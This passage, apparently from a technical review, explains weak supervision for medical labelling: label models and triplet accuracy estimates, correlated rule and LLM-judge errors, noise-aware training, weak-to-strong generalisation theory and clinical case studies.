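| Rule 1 disagrees | 11% | 51% |

If all three vote yes, the odds of yes are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1. If rule 1 votes yes and the others vote no, the odds are 9 / (4 × 7/3), just under even, and the probability of yes is 49 percent. The label model therefore always gives the same label as a majority vote here, and that label is right in 90.2 percent of cases, barely more often than rule 1 alone. Unlike the label model, a majority vote doesn't show which labels are nearly certain and which have close to an even chance of being wrong, as one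 in nine does. If rule 1 were 95 percent accurate, its vote would outweigh the other two combined, and the probability of yes when only rule 1 votes yes would be 67 percent.

If an abstention counts as 0 and is unrelated to the true label, a_i equals β_i × (2α_i − 1), where β_i is the share of cases that rule i votes on and α_i is the share of those votes that are right. A rule that votes on 30 percent of cases and has a_i = 0.24 therefore has 2α_i − 1 = 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8, so 90 percent of its votes are right.

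With exactly three rules, the equations usually have a solution whether or not the errors are unrelated, so the agreement rates are little help in detecting related errors. With more rules, each belongs to several triplets, and the accuracy estimates from those triplets should roughly match if the errors are unrelated. If all 14 Vanderbilt functions were independent, each would belong to 78 triplets. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all triplets. When they used randomly chosen single triplets instead, performance fell by 23.8 points on average.

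They also compared the F1 scores of end models trained on labels from a majority vote, a later version of data programming, and their own method.

| Task | Majority vote | Data programming | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news | 19.3 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
| Spam comments | 88.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment about the weather | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Television interviews with Bernie Sanders | 58.0 | 8.7 | 91.9 |

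On the married-couples task, the triplet method estimated its parameters in 0.017 seconds, while data programming took 7.5 seconds. Using estimated accuracies made a large difference on this task but very little on the weather task, which had 103 sources. On the interview task, data programming did far worse than a majority vote. This version treated each video frame as a separate case, while the triplet method also modelled the links between neighbouring frames. Another method that modelled those links scored 92.0, so data programming probably scored low more because its model of the data was wrong than because it estimated that model poorly.

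All of these systems used some true labels. Fu and colleagues used a hand-labelled development set of 50 to 9,479 examples for each task to choose settings for the label model and the end model. The accuracy estimates do not use those labels, but the scores in the table partly depend on them.

### How much unlabelled data the estimates need

Agreement rates from a small sample are imprecise, and the triplet formula can magnify the error. With 1,000 cases, the 62 percent agreement between rules 2 and 3 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the sample showed 60.5 percent, about one standard error too low, and the other two rates were exact, the estimate for rule 1 would rise from 90 to nearly 93 percent. With 100,000 cases, an error of one standard error would raise the estimate by about a quarter of a point.

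Ratner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of unlabelled cases needed for a given precision grows at the same rate as the number of labelled cases needed in ordinary supervised learning. Apart from a logarithmic factor, halving the error takes four times as many cases in both settings. The number of labelling functions can stay fixed as the data grow, so an expert can write the rules once and then gain precision by collecting more unlabelled records.

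The theorem's conditions are much narrower than this summary suggests. It assumes equally common classes and at least 2,000 labelling functions, with accuracies between 80 and 90 percent and coverages between 30 and 50 percent. Ratner and colleagues chose 2,000 to simplify the statement, but the version in their appendix still requires almost 1,900 with these accuracies and coverages. Their applications used between 7 and 146 labelling functions.

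The guarantee is also loose. With 2,000 functions, the formula requires about 313,000 unlabelled cases to keep the typical error in the estimated accuracies below 10 percentage points. Since the theorem already places every accuracy between 80 and 90 percent, guessing any value in that range would do as well. Reducing the typical error to one point would take about 40 million cases. Real label models may need far fewer, because such bounds cover the worst case. The theorem is good evidence that more unlabelled data will help when the model is right, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether it has enough functions and records.

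### What the calculations assume

The theorem for the simple model rests on three main assumptions:

- The model family is right, which means that some values of α and β reproduce the true pattern of votes and labels.
- The functions' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If several rules share a mistake, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the model may give them too much weight.
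- The votes carry all the information that the features hold about the label. Two patients with the same votes must have the same risk, even if one of them received twice the dose of opioids.

The third assumption is hard to believe in medicine, because it would require the experts' rules to capture everything useful in the record. Fu and colleagues relax the first assumption. Their bound on the end model's error includes a term for the distance between the label model and reality. More unlabelled data shrinks the other terms but not this one.

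The triplet step also needs rules that are better than chance, for two reasons. The square root gives the size of a_1 but not its sign, so the analyst has to assume that the rules are right more often than wrong on average to choose between an accuracy of 90 percent and one of 10 percent. Rules close to chance also make the formula unstable. If rule 3 had an accuracy of 52 percent, its average product with rule 2 would be only 0.024. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of that product is about 0.032, so the analyst could easily divide by almost zero.

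None of these methods refers to the construct, so *Y* is whatever two-valued quantity best explains why the rules agree. If most rules for respiratory depression responded to severe illness in general, the label model could estimate high accuracies for them that measured how well they detect severe illness.

### Rare outcomes and unequal error rates

The triplet derivation also assumes that each rule has the same error rate in both classes. Without this assumption, the average of the product may not equal the product of the averages, even if the rules are independent given the true label. If all the rules are more accurate on negative cases than on positive ones, the mix of classes alone makes them tend to be right together and wrong together, so their agreement exceeds a_i × a_j.

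Rules for rare outcomes nearly always have unequal error rates. If a complication affects 1 percent of patients, a rule with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity flags about 11 percent of patients, and only one in 12 of those has the complication. Experts therefore tend to write rules that raise few false alarms but miss many cases.

Suppose three independent rules each have a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 99 percent for this complication. Any two of them agree on 97.5 percent of patients. The triplet formula estimates each rule's accuracy at 98.8 percent, close to the true 98.5 percent. But almost all of this accuracy comes from patients without the complication. The table shows the result when a label model with the correct 1 percent prevalence uses 98.8 percent as each rule's accuracy on both classes.

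| Rules that flag the patient | Share of all true cases | Correct probability | Probability with one accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| Two | 37.5% | 93% | 44% |
| One | 37.5% | 11% | 0.01% |
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost zero |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, this label model finds one in eight true cases, while a plain majority vote finds half of them. The label model treats misses as very rare, but each rule misses half of the true cases.

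The full algorithm of Fu and colleagues avoids most of this damage. It calculates separate error rates for the two classes from the estimated accuracy, the share of patients whom the rule flags, and the prevalence, which the user normally supplies. In the example, it estimates a sensitivity of 62 percent instead of the true 50, and gives a patient with two flags a 95 percent probability of having the complication. Because only one patient in 100 has the complication, overestimating overall accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point raises the estimated sensitivity by 12 points. If the user put the prevalence at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimated sensitivity would be 74 percent.

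Shin and colleagues analyse a version of the triplet method that does not assume equal error rates and instead solves a quadratic equation to obtain a separate accuracy for each class. Its guarantee is weaker because the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases instead of four. This version also requires the user to know the prevalence. Dawid and Skene's full model estimates the prevalence from the votes, but 10,000 patients would include only about 100 with the complication, and the estimate of every rule's sensitivity would depend on those 100.

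These methods can work even when positive examples are rare. Only 3 percent of the examples in the interview task were positive, and the triplet method still reached an F1 score of 91.9. But people could watch a sample of the video to check whether Bernie Sanders was being interviewed, which provided labelled examples for tuning and a way to measure prevalence. Confirmed cases of opioid-induced respiratory depression are scarce, and published incidence figures vary too widely to establish its prevalence.

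## When labelling functions make the same mistakes

In the previous section, the label model recovered accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent for three invented rules from their agreement alone. Now suppose the rules respond to a proxy, P, instead of the construct. For instance, P could be severe illness in general and the construct respiratory depression. The rules match P in 90, 80 and 70 percent of cases, P matches the construct in 70 percent of cases, and the rules have no other connection to the construct. The rules agree with one another exactly as often as before, so the label model estimates the same three accuracies.

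The true accuracies are much lower. A rule is right about the construct if it reads P correctly and P is right, or if it misreads P and P is wrong. For rule 1, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, or 66 percent. The same calculation gives 62 percent for rule 2 and 58 percent for rule 3. The table shows how often the majority is right in each situation.

| Pattern of votes | Share of cases | If the rules track the construct | If the rules track P |
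|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules agree | 51% | 98.8% | 69.5% |
| Rule 3 disagrees | 23% | 94% | 68% |
| Rule 2 disagrees | 15% | 84% | 64% |
| Rule 1 disagrees | 11% | 51% | 50% |

A unanimous yes is therefore right 69.5 percent of the time, while the label model's estimate is 98.8 percent. No amount of unlabelled data can show which of the last two columns applies, because both situations produce the same distribution of votes. Adding more rules that respond to P does not help either. With 14 such rules, all the triplets would give consistent accuracies, because the rules' errors about P are unrelated, and the label model would become even more confident. A few reference labels would help much more. In 20 cases with unanimous votes, a reviewer would find about six errors if the rules tracked P and probably none if they tracked the construct.

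Relying on agreement can also make the most accurate rule look like the least accurate. Suppose the expert adds a fourth rule that responds directly to the construct and is right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to P or to the other rules. The label model treats P as the true label because P explains most of the agreement. The fourth rule matches P in only 66 percent of cases, so the model estimates its accuracy at about 66 percent.

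| Rule | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |

An expert who discarded the rule with the lowest estimate would lose the only one that responds to the construct itself.

### Mistakes that only some rules share

A label model can allow for shared mistakes if they affect only a few of the rules. The usual tool is a dependency graph, which has one point for the true label and one for each rule. A line joins two rules if their votes are related even among cases with the same true label. If the rules are conditionally independent, no line joins any two of them. At Vanderbilt, a line would probably join the two naloxone rules, which search for the same words.

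An example using the original three rules, which track the construct, shows why the lines matter. The expert adds a copying rule that repeats rule 2's vote in half of all cases and otherwise votes independently with 80 percent accuracy. If both rules vote yes, a label model that assumes independence multiplies the odds of yes by 4 × 4 = 16, which gives a probability of 94 percent when the classes are equally common. The correct factor is only 6, which gives 86 percent, because the copying rule's vote often adds no new information.

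An analyst can detect this link from the votes alone. Triplets that include rules 1 and 3 correctly estimate the accuracy of both rule 2 and the copying rule at 80 percent. If the two rules' errors were unrelated, they would agree in 68 percent of cases, but they agree in 84 percent. An analyst who missed the link and put both of them in a triplet with rule 1 would estimate rule 1's accuracy at 79 percent instead of 90, and rule 2's at 91 percent instead of 80.

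Algorithms for learning dependencies search for such links among all the rules at once. One type inverts the covariance matrix of the votes. An entry near zero in the inverse means that two rules are nearly unrelated after accounting for all the others. The missing label links every pair of rules, so the algorithm first separates this general pattern from the few pairs that stand out. A second type models each rule's vote given the votes of the others and keeps the dependencies whose estimated strength exceeds a threshold. Neither type would detect the shared proxy P, because a single factor explains all the agreement there and no pair stands out. A third type analyses the rules' code to find those that use the same inputs.

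Adding dependencies to a label model can also do harm. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) used 135 rules to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and 85 rules to tell professors' biographies from teachers'. Each film rule looked for a word or a pair of words, and many were plainly related. The rule for "not worth" should correct the vote of the rule for "worth", for example, and "highly recommend" should reinforce "recommend". The researchers ranked the possible dependencies by how strongly the true training labels supported them, then added them to the label model, strongest first.

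The measure of the end model was its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Modelling the 5 or 15 strongest dependencies raised this by less than half a percentage point on the film reviews. Compared with ignoring dependencies, modelling more than a handful lowered it by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other. Using dependencies that an algorithm had learned from the votes also led to worse results.

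One likely reason is that there is little data on the weaker dependencies. Rühling Cachay and colleagues scored the evidence for dependencies in a training set of 25,000 reviews. The correction of "worth" by "not worth" scored 238, but the correction of "great" by "nothing great" scored only 15. They suspect that the true votes were close to independent and that the larger models needed more data, but they have no precise explanation. They prove that wrongly added dependencies can shift the probability for a case by at most a quarter of their combined strength, plus half of any resulting change in the accuracy parameters. Forty such dependencies with a strength of 0.05 each could therefore shift a probability by as much as 50 percentage points, even if the accuracy parameters stayed the same.

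They advise ignoring dependencies at first and comparing label models on a small set of true labels. This seems sensible for a large set of keyword rules, most of which concern different words. It is less convincing for a set like Vanderbilt's, where a few high-coverage rules may depend on the same phrase in the notes.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Evaluators often combine several LLM judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from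 100 people, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. On the first dataset, the average over all pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this average into a number of effective votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

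effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were unrelated, and as one vote if their errors always coincided. Five judges with the same average correlation, 0.391, count as 1.95 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges could not count as more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.56 votes.

Kohli also simulated how often a majority vote would be right if judges with the same individual error rates voted independently. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. The last row of the table comes from an additional test in which the judges had to pick the better of two AI answers.

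| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote of the panel | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better of two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did worse than its best member on three of the four tasks, and on the first task the difference was within the margin of error. An evaluator without reference labels would not know which judge was best, so this result does not make a single judge the better choice in practice.

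Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. In the first dataset, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was right for 90.9 percent of them. If the judges had made errors independently, it would have been right for more than 99.9 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and they gave the same wrong label on 29 of them. The panel wrongly chose "contradiction" for about half of the 51, although that was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of the dataset. This looks like a shared bias rather than chance.

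Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of people gave the panel's answer. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation. Even when at least 80 percent of people agreed on the label, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. In Kohli's simulation, differences in difficulty explained 7 percent of the gap between 72 and 94 percent, or 13.5 percent when the simulation sorted items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

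Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Prompting the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These figures apply to nine models, most of which now have successors, so an evaluator with a newer panel would have to measure the correlation again.

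### Invalid feedback that every judge accepted

Shared errors do more damage when they all point in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, for example because it referred to code that was not in the student's program.

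Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Twenty-six percent of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges, and only 2 percent were caught by all of them. If each judge had independently missed 80 percent of the invalid items, only about 4 percent (0.8¹⁴) would have been missed by all 14.

A majority vote rejected 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues instead rejected an item whenever at least four judges called it invalid. This rule rejected 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. However, they needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold, and no voting threshold can reject an item that every judge accepts.

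A label model could easily rate judges this lenient as accurate. Since so little of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5 percent of the time and would agree perfectly with any other judge that did the same. Jain and colleagues estimated the judges' error rates and each model's share of valid feedback from the judges' verdicts alone. Their estimates of that share were wrong by up to 15.8 percentage points, a larger error than simple voting produced.

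### Separating quality from shared bias

Kohli argues that better ways of combining votes cannot solve this problem, because the panel provides about two independent votes and no weighting scheme can add a third. On the first dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7 percent of items, slightly less than a majority vote. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires reference labels, raised accuracy only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. A method that also used the correlations between errors improved the results on three tasks but lowered them from 88.7 to 86.2 percent on the fourth.

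This conclusion goes further than the formula supports, because the number of effective votes describes an average with equal weights. Suppose judge A's score equals an answer's quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's equals the quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula counts them as one vote. But twice A's score minus B's score equals the quality. If the quality is 6 and the bonus is 1, the scores are 7 and 8, and 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The right weights are hard to find because B's score minus A's gives the length bonus, and the scores alone don't show which of the two results is the quality.

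Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a method for finding such weights. They assume that the judges' scores depend on quality and on confounders, which are other features, such as length or formatting, that influence several judges at once. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the inverse covariance matrix of the scores, which shows how each pair of judges varies together after allowing for all the other judges.
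2. Split this matrix into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other represents a small number of factors that influence many judges.
3. Extract the factors from the second part, along with a number for each judge that shows how strongly each factor influences it.
4. Decide which factor is quality.
5. Use the influence of that factor on each judge to combine the scores into one estimate of quality for each item.

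The third step has two versions. CARE-SVD, which suits graded scores, uses a standard matrix decomposition. CARE-Tensor, which suits yes-or-no qualities, sorts the judges into three groups, with no direct links between judges in different groups. It then analyses the average products of scores across the groups, much as the triplet formula does with three rules. It can then estimate how the judges score items for each combination of quality (good or bad) and confounder (present or absent).

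The fourth step needs information from outside the scores. By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality, which assumes that quality causes more shared variation than any confounder. If length influenced the judges more than quality did, this default would select length. The user can instead choose the factor that influences the judges most evenly, or the one that best matches a small set of human ratings. CARE also depends on judges responding differently to quality and to the confounders. If every judge gave the same bonus for length, or if every judge tracked P, the scores would contain only one factor.

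Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE reduced error by up to 26.8 percent compared with a majority vote, which is a weak method for graded scores. That largest reduction was on a dataset of ratings for AI answers, where the reduction compared with a plain average was about 9 percent. The dataset's reference scores also came partly from GPT-4, so they may share some of the judges' biases. Across the six datasets with graded scores, CARE reduced error by 3 to 25 percent relative to the best of four simpler methods.

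One version of CARE or the other had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences. But the two versions sometimes performed very differently. On one dataset of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5 percent of the time, a majority vote 62.6 percent, and CARE-SVD 54.3 percent. An evaluator would need some reference labels to know which version to use. The team also tuned CARE's settings on 15 percent of each dataset, so the results do not show how well CARE works without any labels.

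In a test with deliberately worthless answers, CARE removed one shared mistake completely but only part of a very similar one. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote marked it as correct in 67.4 percent of cases, and CARE-Tensor never did. When it consisted only of the word "Solution", the majority vote marked it as correct in 55.8 percent of cases and CARE-Tensor in 37.1 percent.

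Kohli expects CARE to have the same limit as the other methods, but did not test it. Kohli's reason is that judges from the same family make only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families. This is weak evidence against CARE, which does not assume that confounders are shared within families. On Kohli's first dataset, at least one judge gave the correct label for 94.9 percent of the items, so a method that picked the right judge for each item could do much better than 72 percent. However, CARE succeeded with small models that mostly gave graded scores, which contain more information than votes. It is not known whether CARE would improve a panel of stronger models that vote for one of three labels.

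### Panels with few items to judge

Methods that estimate each judge's reliability need enough items, and many evaluation sets with human ratings contain only a few hundred. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model has a table of error rates with 25 entries for each judge, or 125 entries for a panel of five. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applied this model to 50 news summaries, and 86 percent of the entries were based on fewer than five observations.

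AGORA needs only 25 numbers for the same panel. It uses a type of model from educational testing, in which an exam candidate has a hidden ability that some questions measure more sharply than others. In AGORA, each item has a hidden quality. Each judge has a sensitivity, which describes how steeply its scores rise with quality, and four thresholds, which describe how strictly it uses the scale. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to the square of its sensitivity, so a judge that is twice as sensitive counts about four times as much. Because some judges may be almost useless, the model also reduces a judge's weight towards zero unless the scores suggest that the judge is useful.

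The table shows the rank correlation between five judges' combined scores and human ratings, averaged over 50 random sets of 50 items. A value of 1 means that both put the items in the same order.

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
| CARE with default settings | 0.534 | 0.662 | 0.405 |
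| AGORA | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |

AGORA did best on all three tasks, but its lead was small, and CARE might have done better with tuned settings. With all 1,600 news summaries, AGORA scored 0.556 and Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.555, so AGORA's advantage over that method on this task is limited to small sets.

AGORA's advantage over a plain average grows when some judges are poor. Ahn took panels of five or seven judges and added up to eight more that scored at random. On the news summaries, the correlation for a plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Judges that score at random are easy to detect from agreement alone, because their scores don't correlate with the other judges' scores.

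Ahn also compared the weights of 14 judges with how closely each judge's scores matched human ratings, and found rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the task. On these benchmarks, what the judges' scores had in common was therefore at least related to what people meant by quality. But AGORA assumes that quality is the only thing connecting the scores, and Ahn leaves other connections to future work. If all five judges gave longer summaries higher scores, the model would count length as part of quality and could give the most weight to the judge that did so most consistently.

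## What the trained model learns from the labels

An end model can score the cases on which every rule abstains, and it can use inputs that the rules cannot use. In radiology, for example, rules can generate labels from the written reports, and the end model can learn to predict those labels from the scans. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, point out that this suits clinical use because a new scan usually has no report yet.

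### The noise-aware loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The label model supplies only a probability, so Ratner and colleagues use the expected loss. They calculate the loss for each possible label and weight it by the label model's probability. If *p* is the label model's probability of yes and *q* is the end model's, then

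noise-aware loss = −*p* × log *q* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*)

In an earlier example, one rule voted yes, a less accurate one voted no and a third abstained, which gave a *p* of 69 percent. If the end model gives yes a probability of 90 percent, the loss is 0.69 × 0.105 + 0.31 × 2.303 = 0.79. The table compares this with the loss for a plain label of yes.

| End model's probability of yes | Loss with a plain yes | Noise-aware loss |
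|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 69% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.43 |

A plain yes trains the end model towards a prediction of 100 percent, while a label of 69 percent, used with the noise-aware loss, trains it towards 69 percent. Confident labels also have more influence. For a model that starts at 50 percent, a label of 99 percent has about 2.6 times as much influence as one of 69 percent, because the influence is proportional to the difference between the label and the model's prediction.

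The formula treats *p* as correct. If the rules share a proxy and the label model outputs 98.8 percent when the correct probability is 69.5 percent, training pushes the end model towards 98.8 percent.

### Errors that average out and errors that the model copies

Suppose the rules label 800 of 1,000 positive cases as positive and the other 200 as negative, and none of the end model's features distinguishes the two groups. The model's best prediction is then an 80 percent probability of being positive for every case. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it classifies all 1,000 correctly, even though one label in five was wrong.

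Now suppose the 200 mislabelled cases come from a ward where nurses write short notes, and note length is one of the features. The model can then reduce its loss by predicting a negative label for cases with short notes, so it repeats all 200 errors.

Even scattered errors can do harm if there are enough of them. If the rules have a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, only about 45 percent of patients with a true risk of 90 percent receive a positive label. A model that learned the labels perfectly would give these patients a predicted risk of about 45 percent, and would miss all of them at a cut-off of 50 percent. It would still rank them above patients with a lower risk, so a lower cut-off could solve the problem.

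Whether label errors are scattered depends on the end model's input. A rule repeats its mistakes, so a model trained on the same text could learn the phrase that triggers them. A model trained only on the scans can't learn that phrase, which gives some protection. But if radiologists wrote shorter reports for scans from portable machines, and the rules missed more cases in those reports, the model could learn to recognise the machine and predict fewer cases from its scans.

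### When a student can beat its teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. In weak supervision, the expert's rules are the teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two effects: the student corrects some wrong labels, and it performs well on cases without labels.

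Earlier theory explained neither effect. The 2016 guarantee for data programming assumed that the features add no information beyond the votes. Lang and colleagues note that training an end model would then bring no gain. They also apply the later error bound of Fu and colleagues to a simple task with two equally common classes. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the bound allows the end model to be wrong on up to 36 percent of the labelled cases and on every unlabelled case.

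Their own explanation relies on neighbours, which are cases that a good model should treat alike, such as a text and its paraphrase:

1. Many cases with wrong labels have neighbours with correct labels.
2. The student usually gives neighbours the same label.
3. If the student is right about the correctly labelled cases, it must also be right about their mislabelled neighbours, even though this contradicts the labels it learned from.

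A number *c*, called the expansion, measures how well the first condition holds. If *c* is 0.85 and the student is right about 90 percent of the correctly labelled cases, at least 76 percent (0.85 × 0.9) of the mislabelled cases have a neighbour among them. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + label error × (1 − 1.5*c*)

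Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The rule abstained if the two words appeared equally often. The student was a simple classifier that used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

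| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error where it votes | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the rule abstains | 16% | 29% |

For negative reviews, the student disagreed with 12 percent of the labels, so the formula gives a maximum error of 12 + 11 × (1 − 1.27), or about 9 percent. This is below the rule's 11 percent, and a tighter version of the bound gave 5 percent. For positive reviews, the bound was 37 percent, too high to guarantee any correction, and none occurred. The estimates of *c* are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers could search only some of the possible sets of cases for the worst one.

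The type of student model also matters. A model that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing about other reviews. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared language models pretrained on one million, ten million and 100 billion words and then trained on weak labels. Early in training, the predictions of the model with the most pretraining matched the true labels more closely than the weak ones. Later, they drifted towards the weak labels, including their mistakes. The models with little pretraining fitted the weak labels first and struggled to become more accurate than those labels at any stage. It therefore helps to stop training a well-pretrained model before it drifts, but finding the right point usually takes some true labels.

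Much of the interest in this subject comes from experiments by Burns and colleagues. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a roughly GPT-4-level model that learned only from the labels of a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

Several recent theoretical papers derive exact conditions for a student to improve on its teacher, but for much simpler models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. They also identify when the improvement is smaller or disappears. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*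 shows that, in one setting, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of teacher labels lies between a lower and an upper limit, so more labels do not always help.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the teacher's error into variance, which depends on the sample it learned from, and bias, which would remain with any sample. If variance dominates, the student can always improve faster than the teacher as data increases. The student can reduce bias only under further conditions. The result is less encouraging for weak supervision, because an expert's rule was not fitted to a random sample, so most of its error is likely to be bias.

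A student can also fail when the mix of cases differs between the teacher's training data and the data the teacher labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals on an unusual background form a minority group. If this group's share is the same in both datasets, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a change from 10 to 50 percent reduces it about 16 times as much as a change from 10 to 20 percent.

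In this theory, the teacher learns from true labels with only random errors, so the failure can happen without a bad proxy. Liu and colleagues improved results on several image benchmarks by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident. Such retraining is unlikely to help when rules share a mistake, because the student may then be confident in wrong answers.

### Clinical tests with reference labels

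Three early clinical studies compared end models with models trained on hand labels. *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, from 2019, used heart scans from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, to detect aortic valves with two leaflets instead of three, a malformation that affects 0.5 to 2 percent of people. Five rules applied thresholds to the outline of the blood flow: its area, perimeter, roundness, brightness, and ratio of area to squared perimeter. The rules labelled 4,239 patients, 264 of them as positive. The team trained one network on these labels and an identical one on 106 patients whom a cardiologist had labelled.

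The network trained on the rules' labels had an F1 score of 61.4 and a precision of 70 percent, compared with 37.8 and 31 percent for the other network. But only three of the 90 test patients had the malformation. The sensitivities of 60.0 and 53.3 percent are averages over five training runs, so they correspond to nine and eight detections out of a possible 15. The reference labels are also uncertain, because the three cardiologists who labelled the test scans agreed only moderately.

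The team then applied the model to 9,230 new patients, and it flagged 570. A cardiologist reviewed 100 of these and confirmed the malformation in only 28. Another 47 had a different valve disease, and 25 had only turbulent flow or a flaw in the image. One likely reason is that the rules looked for flow with an irregular shape, which other valve diseases also cause. However, clinicians also find these conditions hard to distinguish in the single view the study used.

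Flagged patients were more likely to have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or stroke, over a median of 19 years (10.4 percent against 5.9 percent). The team presents this as evidence that the classifications are medically relevant. The difference is weaker evidence that the model recognises this malformation, because other valve diseases could also raise the risk.

*Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, also from 2019, looked for pain and implant complications in the notes of 6,583 patients with hip replacements. It compared three approaches by F1 score:

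| | Pain and its location | Implant complications |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the rules | 72.1 | 45.6 |
| Network trained on 150 hand-labelled documents | 75.3 | 48.8 |
| Network trained on the rules' labels | 81.3 | 70.2 |

For complications, the rules alone had a sensitivity of 32 percent and the trained network reached 61 percent, with precision still at about 82 percent. The network had therefore learned descriptions of complications that the rules did not contain. The rules alone did better, however, on abnormalities seen in X-rays. Adding more weak labels also eventually stopped helping. The team tried up to 50,000 documents, but the best model used 20,000.

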